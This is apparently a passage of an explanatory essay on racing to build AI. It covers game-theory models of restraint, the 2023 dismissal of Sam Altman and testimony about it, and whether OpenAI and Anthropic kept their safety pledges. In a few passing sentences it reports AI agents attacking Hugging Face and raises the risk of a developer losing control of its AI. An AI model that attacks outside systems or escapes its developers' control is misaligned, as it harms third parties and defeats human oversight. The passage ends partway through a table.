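The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever your rival does, you do better by racing, so you both race and get 2 each, although you would each have got 3 if you had both held back.

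The paper treats a mutual race as worse because AGI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and alignment would prevent only one of them. An aligned AGI would still obey a government or group that wanted to seize power. A country about to lose the race might start a war to prevent it. AI could also make nuclear war more likely, for example by finding the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate. Reducing these dangers takes treaties, laws and trust between governments, and better AI does little to speed those up.

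They also doubt that the country that comes first will dominate. A country might dominate if its AI were far better than anyone else's, but a slight lead might not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep. Spies can steal a finished model, because AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign state. A rival that expects to lose might sabotage or bomb the data centres. The leader could also lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would win.

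These changes do less than the authors suggest. They are technically correct that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the bottom row, but racing still never does worse than holding back. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race.

Their conclusion depends on the claim that one side's choice affects the other's. If racing makes the rival certain to race, it is worth only 1. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival does the same, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of that is more than one in three. The authors warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so one in three is an illustration. They add that cooperation has its own benefits, such as shared safety research, which would break the tie at 3 in favour of holding back. They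 do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no country is ever in that position.

OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT shows how quickly one company's progress can make another hurry. There is less evidence that restraint spreads as easily, and no other company followed when Anthropic held Claude back.

### What a lead is good for

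Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why racing would also damage safety research. In the model, a developer has a capability frontier (how powerful its AI is) and a safety range (how powerful an AI it could handle safely). Capabilities research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the range. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. It needs risk evaluation to locate both, and what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to stop or slow down when they get too close.

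Suppose a company's AI is at level 10 and the company can safely handle level 12. The AI improves by two levels a month, while the level the company can safely handle rises by one. After two months both are at level 14. From then on the company must halve the speed of its AI development to stay safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of safety research consists of evaluations, forecasts and audits meant to show developers when to stop. A company that is racing will not stop, so it gains little from discovering that its next model is unsafe. Supporters of racing rely on safety research to make the race survivable, but racing makes much of that research useless.

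The example also shows what a careful company could do with a lead. If a rival is six months behind, which is 12 levels at full speed, and never slows down, the leader can drop to the safe pace of one level a month and the rival will take 12 months to catch up. After that, the rival will pass the safe limit and the leader can't stop it. That year could be extremely valuable if the leader uses it to make a breakthrough in safety or to persuade the rival to slow down too, but it does nothing for safety if the leader spends it staying in front.

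### When two companies would slow down unprompted

Whether a rival can be persuaded depends on what it stands to gain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this mathematically with two companies that care only about profit. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safe limit on capability, much like Carlsmith's safety range, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. When the more advanced company's AI is above the limit, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

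This example puts simple numbers into their equations. Safety advances at half of full speed. A year of work at full speed raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The risk of disaster is the same at any level above the safe limit. Both companies start exactly at the limit.

If both companies race, each company's profits grow by about 10% a year, because its own progress adds 20% and its rival's subtracts 10%. If both move only as fast as safety allows, profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with the extra 5 percentage points of annual growth.

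| Risk of disaster per year above the limit | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| **Under 5%** | They race, and no promise to slow down would last |
| **5% to 10%** | They may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
| **Over 10%** | They can slow down together, and racing whatever happens no longer makes sense for both |

The upper figure comes from the case of a leader whose rival will never slow down. By dropping to the safe pace, the leader gives up half of the 20% growth it would get from its own progress, or 10% a year. Once the risk is higher than that, the leader is better off slowing down for a while, even though the rival is catching up.

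In the middle row, both companies would be better off slowing down but may still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the safe limit and the rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the beginning. Although this loss is small, the leader races if it expects the rival to keep racing. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it waits, and both stay safe from then on.

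In the model, safety comes when the leader lets the other company catch up, which is nearly the opposite of the advice that a careful company should stay ahead.

Another result counts against planning to race now and slow down at the end. Being above the limit is dangerous even during a pause, because safety still has to catch up. If the companies have gone too far past the limit, waiting is no longer worthwhile for them and they keep racing. In the example above, with a 7% yearly risk and future profits discounted at 15% a year, that happens at about ten months of full-speed progress past the limit, when safety would need about 20 months to catch up.

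Faster safety research makes a race less tempting. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds in the table would fall to 2.5% and 5%.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. On the same assumptions, a 5.5% risk supports mutual restraint only if companies reveal new models within about a year, while at 7% they could take more than four years. So a delay of a few months would matter only when the risk was barely high enough to support restraint. But this part of the model assumes that an AI does no damage until its maker releases it, and OpenAI did not intend to release the AI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

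The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, which excludes Amodei's claim that researchers learn more from stronger AI models. They include only two companies, and with five or six, each would have to trust all the others. Most importantly, they assume that both companies know the risk and agree about it. A chief executive who thinks the danger is far-fetched, as Zuckerberg did in 2016, will behave as if he were in the top row of the table, and a worried rival must then decide how to respond to a company that will not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies do not care about anyone else's losses in a disaster. If companies do care, restraint is easier than the model implies.

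### Did the careful companies pull the others up?

Amodei thinks experience has shown that it is safer for careful companies to lead. He admits to many mistakes but writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy". He also writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, does not accept this. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the top were safe enough, but he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also points to a concession in Amodei's essay that a company in second place can still pull others up, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could have much of the good influence without pushing the frontier forward. He says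 that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

He likes the hiring story but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic know what it likes to hear, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. Amodei also does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, which makes the story hard to check.

The companies' written safety policies are better evidence of copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to develop models past certain levels of capability only if it could meet matching safety standards. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for policies like these at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit, but it went first and showed that a company could do it. A written policy is also the easiest safety measure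 to copy, because the hard part comes later, when the policy requires a company to wait.

More demanding cooperation has been patchy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed voluntary safety commitments and have at times tested each other's models before release, but it doubts that they will do much more together when their leaders so obviously cannot get along. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement on testing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal reached the contract stage before it collapsed, and sees in this a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape.

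The harm from a careful company joining the race is easier to see than the benefit. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards more powerful models, and the hurried launch of ChatGPT is one example. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI might have released a chatbot a few months later anyway, and other companies might have been less careful without Anthropic to embarrass them.

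The companies did begin to work together more closely in 2026. In mid-September, as their leaders publicly called for slower development, OpenAI's head of policy said the company had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei could count this as a success for the race to the top. But because it came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it fits at least as well with Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which rivals hold back once they believe the risk to themselves is high.

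## Was Altman's dismissal in 2023 a fight over speed and safety?

The case for letting careful companies lead assumes that somebody can make them stop. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had that power because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within a week he had his job back and most of the directors who voted against him had lost their seats.

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could no longer rely on what he told them. Many people concluded instead that a cautious board had tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast.

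### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Brockman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2023, the other four signed a document ending Altman's employment. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

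The board told Altman he was fired by video call at noon the next day and put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned. Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion but had no seat on the board, heard the news only minutes before Altman did.

Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The board refused, and late on Sunday it replaced Murati with Shear. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had helped make the decision to fire Altman. On November 21 OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce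 executive, became its chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

### How the press explained it

The board said so little about its reasons that journalists looked for them elsewhere. The day after the dismissal, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported in the *Washington Post* that some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided Silicon Valley into "doomers" and "boomers"; the boomers played down fears of a catastrophe and stressed progress. By Tuesday, American public radio was also using these terms and talking about a "culture war" (WKMS's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2023)).

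The Star's *Rift over future of AI development* tied the dismissal to pace more directly than any other newspaper analysis. It put Altman among those who think releasing AI to the public quickly is essential for finding and fixing its faults. The other camp wanted to finish developing and testing AI in a laboratory first. The article presented this dispute over iterative deployment as the reason Altman lost his job.

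The Economist was more careful. It called the reasons for the dismissal unclear, described worries about the speed of OpenAI's commercial expansion as rumours, and said Altman seemed to sympathise with both doomers and boomers. It also noted that doomers tended to work for companies that were already ahead and kept their models private, while boomers tended to be catching up and preferred open-source software. This division fits the event badly, because OpenAI was further ahead than anyone and kept its models private, which would place Altman with the doomers on commercial grounds. The University of Edinburgh article, published on the day he returned, repeated the two-camp account but called it "overly simplistic".

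### Toner's paper and other evidence of a cautious board

The best-known evidence for the press's explanation is a paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023 for CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked. It is about "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it doesn't follow through. A company risks very little by saying it cares about safety, so it is easier to believe if it also spends money on testing facilities or makes a public commitment that would embarrass it if broken.

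One of the paper's case studies was about how companies release language models. Toner and her co-authors discussed the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. They also discussed Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude, a signal that required a greater sacrifice because the company gave up a commercial lead. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, the paper put Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's, which enraged Altman.

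Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, had praised a competitor in a paper for going slowly, and Altman was angry about it. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. But she also says the press greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when the quarrel happened in late October.

The quarrel didn't split the board into a cautious side and a fast side either. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he found it strange for Toner to publish the article and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at least once. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman, so he can't have done it because he agreed with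 her article.

Sutskever's deposition contains stronger evidence that some directors were concerned about more than Altman's honesty. He said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about the idea, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

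Murati gave a similar impression in a text message to Altman that weekend, quoted by Field. She said that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was relaying their views during a crisis to the man they had fired.

So at least some of the directors cared more about who would control AGI than about whether OpenAI survived. That is broadly a concern about safety, but it doesn't show that they wanted to go more slowly. Anthropic's founders had not left OpenAI to build AI slowly, and directors who thought Altman was dishonest would have worried about him controlling AGI however fast OpenAI was moving.

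The board's choice of Shear also counts against the idea that it wanted to slow down. He thought 2023 was too early for a pause. In a statement posted on his first night in charge, he wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models (Shear, 2023).

Another rumour was that the directors acted out of fear of a research breakthrough called Q*, reportedly an advance in mathematical reasoning. Toner called such reports "totally false", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

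### What the board and Shear said at the time

OpenAI (2023) announced on November 17 that the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". According to the announcement, the independent directors (all but Sutskever) held no equity in the company, though they still had their reputations to defend.

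In a second statement that Sunday, the directors said Altman's lack of transparency had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. They did not complain about the pace of development in either statement. They also gave no example of anything Altman had said or concealed, so staff had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew without being able to check the accusation against him.

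Shear then denied the press's explanation. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He had been in the job only a day and was trying to keep OpenAI's staff, its customers and Microsoft, who would all have been alarmed to hear that the new management wanted to slow down.

Some readers inferred from the word "specific" that safety had played some part, since Shear would otherwise have left the word out. He was more direct in the later interview in which he described his grid. He said he saw no significant difference between Altman's views and the board's on timelines or danger, and thought the dismissal had nothing to do with either. This account is more credible because he was no longer responsible for keeping the company together, though he added that he couldn't know what anyone was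 thinking.

Not everyone at OpenAI who worried about safety sided with the board. Achiam (2023), a researcher there, wrote that in 2019 he had strongly opposed selling AI at all, because of what the incentives would do to the company. He now judged Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but much better than the likely alternatives. He disclosed that he would gain financially if OpenAI did well. Many colleagues who signed the letter probably would too, since a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was at risk.

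### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, which is the most explicit evidence against the press's explanation. The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It rules out concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development" and the company's finances.

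WilmerHale criticized the directors for dismissing Altman in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. But it found that they had acted within their authority and that their public statement had accurately given their reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the board did not have to fire him. The summary neither says that he misled the directors nor clears him of it.

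Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report. The public therefore learned that trust had broken down, but not what Altman had told the directors.

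### Toner's account

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview two months later, quoted in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. The directors, according to her, learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. She also said that on multiple occasions he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change.

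Toner had lost her board seat and was defending the most criticised decision of her career. Two of her examples are also weaker than they sound. OpenAI has said that owning the fund gave Altman no financial interest in it. Readers of the forum post pointed out that staff saw ChatGPT as a minor research preview and that outside developers could already use the model behind it, so Altman might honestly have thought the launch was too small to mention.

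Others on the board apparently disagreed. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

Toner's most serious charge, about the safety processes, was also her vaguest. She did not say which processes she meant or what Altman had said about them. She said nobody had acted earlier because he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and the directors lost faith in him only after years of such incidents.

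### What the trial added

Several of these people testified in Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He wanted Altman removed and $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, and a victory would also have hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers therefore had more reason to ask witnesses whether Altman was honest than whether he was moving too fast.

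All the main witnesses had something at stake.

| Witness | Part in the events of 2023 | Interests by the time of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Sutskever** | Wrote the case against Altman, voted to fire him, then asked for him back | Had founded his own AI company; kept a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value; thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees |
| **Murati** | Supplied much of the evidence, then asked for Altman back | Ran her own AI company |
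| **Toner** | Voted to fire Altman | Was defending her decision |
| **Zilis** | Had left the board before the dismissal | Worked for another of Musk's companies; mother of four of his children |
| **Altman** | Lost his job and regained it | Was defending his position and a company valued at $852 billion |

Sutskever confirmed he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request. On the first page, he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. He told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he put it slightly differently, saying he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but could do nothing until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent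 the memo in a self-deleting email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The deposition shows that some of this evidence was thin. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer went through several of the memo's allegations with him, he said he had not checked them with the other people involved. His claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour relied on Murati's account of what another executive had told her. Asked about one alleged lie, he said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This could have been a lie or a manager's attempt to avoid an argument.

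Murati's complaints were also mainly about how Altman ran the company. She objected to speed because it caused disorder. Field quotes a document she wrote in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, in which she described OpenAI's approach as "do-everything and do it fast" and said that constant panic produced "chaos and churn". In her testimony she called her concerns "completely management related". She said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation.

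One of her accusations did concern safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. But his evidence came from Murati, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. He had not checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

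Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The witnesses against him disagreed about whether he should have lost his job, and some had changed their minds within days. But Sutskever, Murati and Toner all said under oath that he had not been reliably honest with colleagues or directors. Sutskever and Murati had both asked for his return, so their testimony is harder to dismiss as an excuse for firing him.

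### When honesty is a safety question

The evidence supports the directors' explanation better than the press's. The directors said in 2023 that Altman had not been candid, and the 2026 testimony was mostly about the same thing. Nobody who took part in the decision has said that the board fired him for building AI too fast.

But misleading a board about safety reviews is also a safety problem. Suppose a director is happy for OpenAI to release models as fast as it can, provided each one passes its review. If the chief executive wrongly tells her that a model is exempt, she can no longer tell whether the company is meeting her condition. That gives her as much reason to fire him as it gives a director who wants fewer releases.

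WilmerHale's findings and Toner's account can therefore both be true. WilmerHale concluded that the directors did not act because they thought a product was unsafe or development too fast, while Toner said that they could not find out whether the safety processes worked. The summary does not prove that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Sutskever also linked the dismissal to safety at the trial, where he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*).

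It is still unclear how much safety mattered to the directors compared with the fund, the launch of ChatGPT and the quarrels among executives. But OpenAI's case for building quickly depended on slowing down at critical junctures, and a board that could not trust reports about safety reviews would have had trouble recognising such a juncture.

### The lessons people drew

In a May 2024 essay for the *Economist*, quoted by Hetzner, Toner and McCauley concluded that no AI company can be trusted to regulate itself. They argued that if any company could have done so, it would have been OpenAI, but that from their experience "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

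The five days in November support them in one important respect. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that the decision was within their discretion, whatever it thought of their haste. But the directors could not make employees work for his successor. Microsoft's offer would have let employees leave together and continue the same research under Altman, without a nonprofit overseeing them. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in control of a company with almost no employees.

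Toner and McCauley also have an interest in this conclusion, because it lets them blame the structure for a failure that was partly their own. Sutskever said that the board rushed because it was inexperienced. He had also seriously misjudged his colleagues, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way. Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen, wrote on his first night that they had handled the dismissal "very badly". The board acted clumsily, kept its evidence secret and could not remove a popular chief executive. It might have done better if it had published its evidence and prepared the staff.

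Other people thought the safety movement had done itself lasting harm. Critics blamed the dismissal on effective altruism, since some of the directors had ties to it. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported that Andreessen spent that weekend posting furiously about "doomers". Read (2023) declared in his title, *The end of business-class AI doomerism*, that fear of AI had lost its place in respectable business. If the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, the movement was suffering for a decision that was not about safety. The directors' silence made this worse, because people who heard no reasons assumed the motive was ideological.

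The result also looked like a bigger victory for the accelerationists than it was. Altman was back, and two of the three independent directors who had fired him had left the board. But OpenAI published its first policy on catastrophic risks within a month of his return, though the resignations of 2024 soon raised doubts about how seriously it took such work. The accelerationists also hadn't defeated a plan to slow down, since there is no good evidence that the board had one.

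In his deposition, Sutskever drew the lesson that whoever controls AGI will most likely be very good at gaining and using power, and that choosing between such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

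## Did the companies keep the promises meant to make speed safe?

Company leaders who defended speed also promised to expand their safety work as their models became more capable. After the board failed to remove Altman, it was mostly up to the companies whether they kept such promises.

Critics often accuse the companies of breaking their word, and some of these accusations are unfair. A company that says it will publish a safety plan by May and doesn't has broken a promise. If it openly replaces a strict rule with a looser one, it has revised its policy, which may be just as bad for safety but is not dishonest. Critics also sometimes expect restraint that a company never promised, and treat its absence as a broken promise.

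### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast amount of compute.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. This was more than many people in the field had expected, but the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold a year, the promised amount's share of it would fall from 20% in July 2023 to 5% after a year and about 0.3% after three years. So even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, its alignment work would not necessarily have kept up with its models.

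OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised share. They said managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

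Nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share at around 1–2%. If that is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it falls short under the first two readings but is enough, so far, under the third. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might count.

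OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the promise it had made in July 2023. But the original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described the team's work as additional to making products like ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's broader wording, testing and filtering those products could count towards the 20%.

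OpenAI appears to have broken its promise. If it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it probably wouldn't have disbanded the team in the first. It could still show otherwise by publishing how much compute it has used on the problem.

### The resignations of 2024 and the exit agreements

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the week it disbanded their team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to "ship" a change of culture, according to Goldman (2024). He joined Anthropic later that month.

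Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while one said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after that fight, and the sources thought he was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more of the pledged chips.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI's safety work had to improve to match the stakes of each new model. They said the company would focus much more on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This follows from Altman's argument that people learn to make AI safe by building it. But OpenAI had created its Superalignment team because it expected its existing alignment methods to fail on superintelligence, and testing present models might not show how those methods would fail.

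At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). These people knew more about the company's safety work than outsiders did, though researchers leave for many reasons and rivals were eager to hire them.

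Former employees also had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement forbade criticism. They were told they would lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign, and OpenAI could take it back if they signed and later broke the agreement. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their equity.

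After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would change the paperwork. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know, though a chief executive may sign a document without reading every clause.

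The exit agreements broke no public promise, but they fit badly with what OpenAI had said about wanting the world to scrutinise its work. Altman promised to fix the agreements, and OpenAI kept that promise by releasing former employees from the restrictions and telling them it would not cancel their equity.

Two watchdog groups later collected the complaints about OpenAI's safety culture in "The OpenAI Files", which drew on legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts, according to Fortune (2025).

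### Shorter tests and looser rules at OpenAI

Altman and Brockman promised "rigorous testing" in their reply to Leike. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

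In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, and that some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. The company replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that put thousands of known questions to a model. It helps less when testers are looking for behaviour nobody has thought of, because they need time to notice something odd and follow it up. But OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period. It had written in February 2023 that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, and people reasonably took this to mean tests would get longer.

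OpenAI set out its rules in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The company said it would rate each model's danger in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would not release a model whose danger remained "high" after safeguards, and it would stop developing one whose danger remained "critical".

A revision in April 2025 added an exception under which OpenAI might reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

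The reasoning is that caution does less good when people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's public model will help anyone make a dangerous virus. A would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI loses customers and prevents few attacks.

But the exception makes OpenAI's standards depend on the least careful company. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and its rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 70% and its safeguards would still count as stronger. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the extra risk was meaningful, while losing business to that rival. The case for careful companies taking the lead assumes that they will stay careful even when others do not.

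OpenAI published the exception, so it revised its policy rather than breaking a promise. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had also loosened a requirement to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes.

OpenAI did apply the new framework when it was inconvenient. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and turned on the corresponding safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do serious harm.

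### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the template for such documents. It sorted AI systems into safety levels, each with its own rules on security and misuse. It also committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up.

The policy did affect how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that the new model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under the stricter rules of the policy's third level, with filters to block dangerous answers and better protection against theft.

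But shortly before that release, Anthropic narrowed the security rule so that the third level no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to systems that handled the model. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, criticised the change. The company might have had good technical reasons, since insiders are very hard to stop, but it changed the rule just before it would have had to comply with it.

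In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central pledge. *Time* magazine reported that the company would no longer bind itself to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead".

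Anthropic had other reasons too. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It thought no single company could provide some of the security needed at higher levels, and governments had not acted as it had hoped. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

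Both companies had been widening their exceptions for some time.

| Policy | When the company could go ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, after consulting governments |
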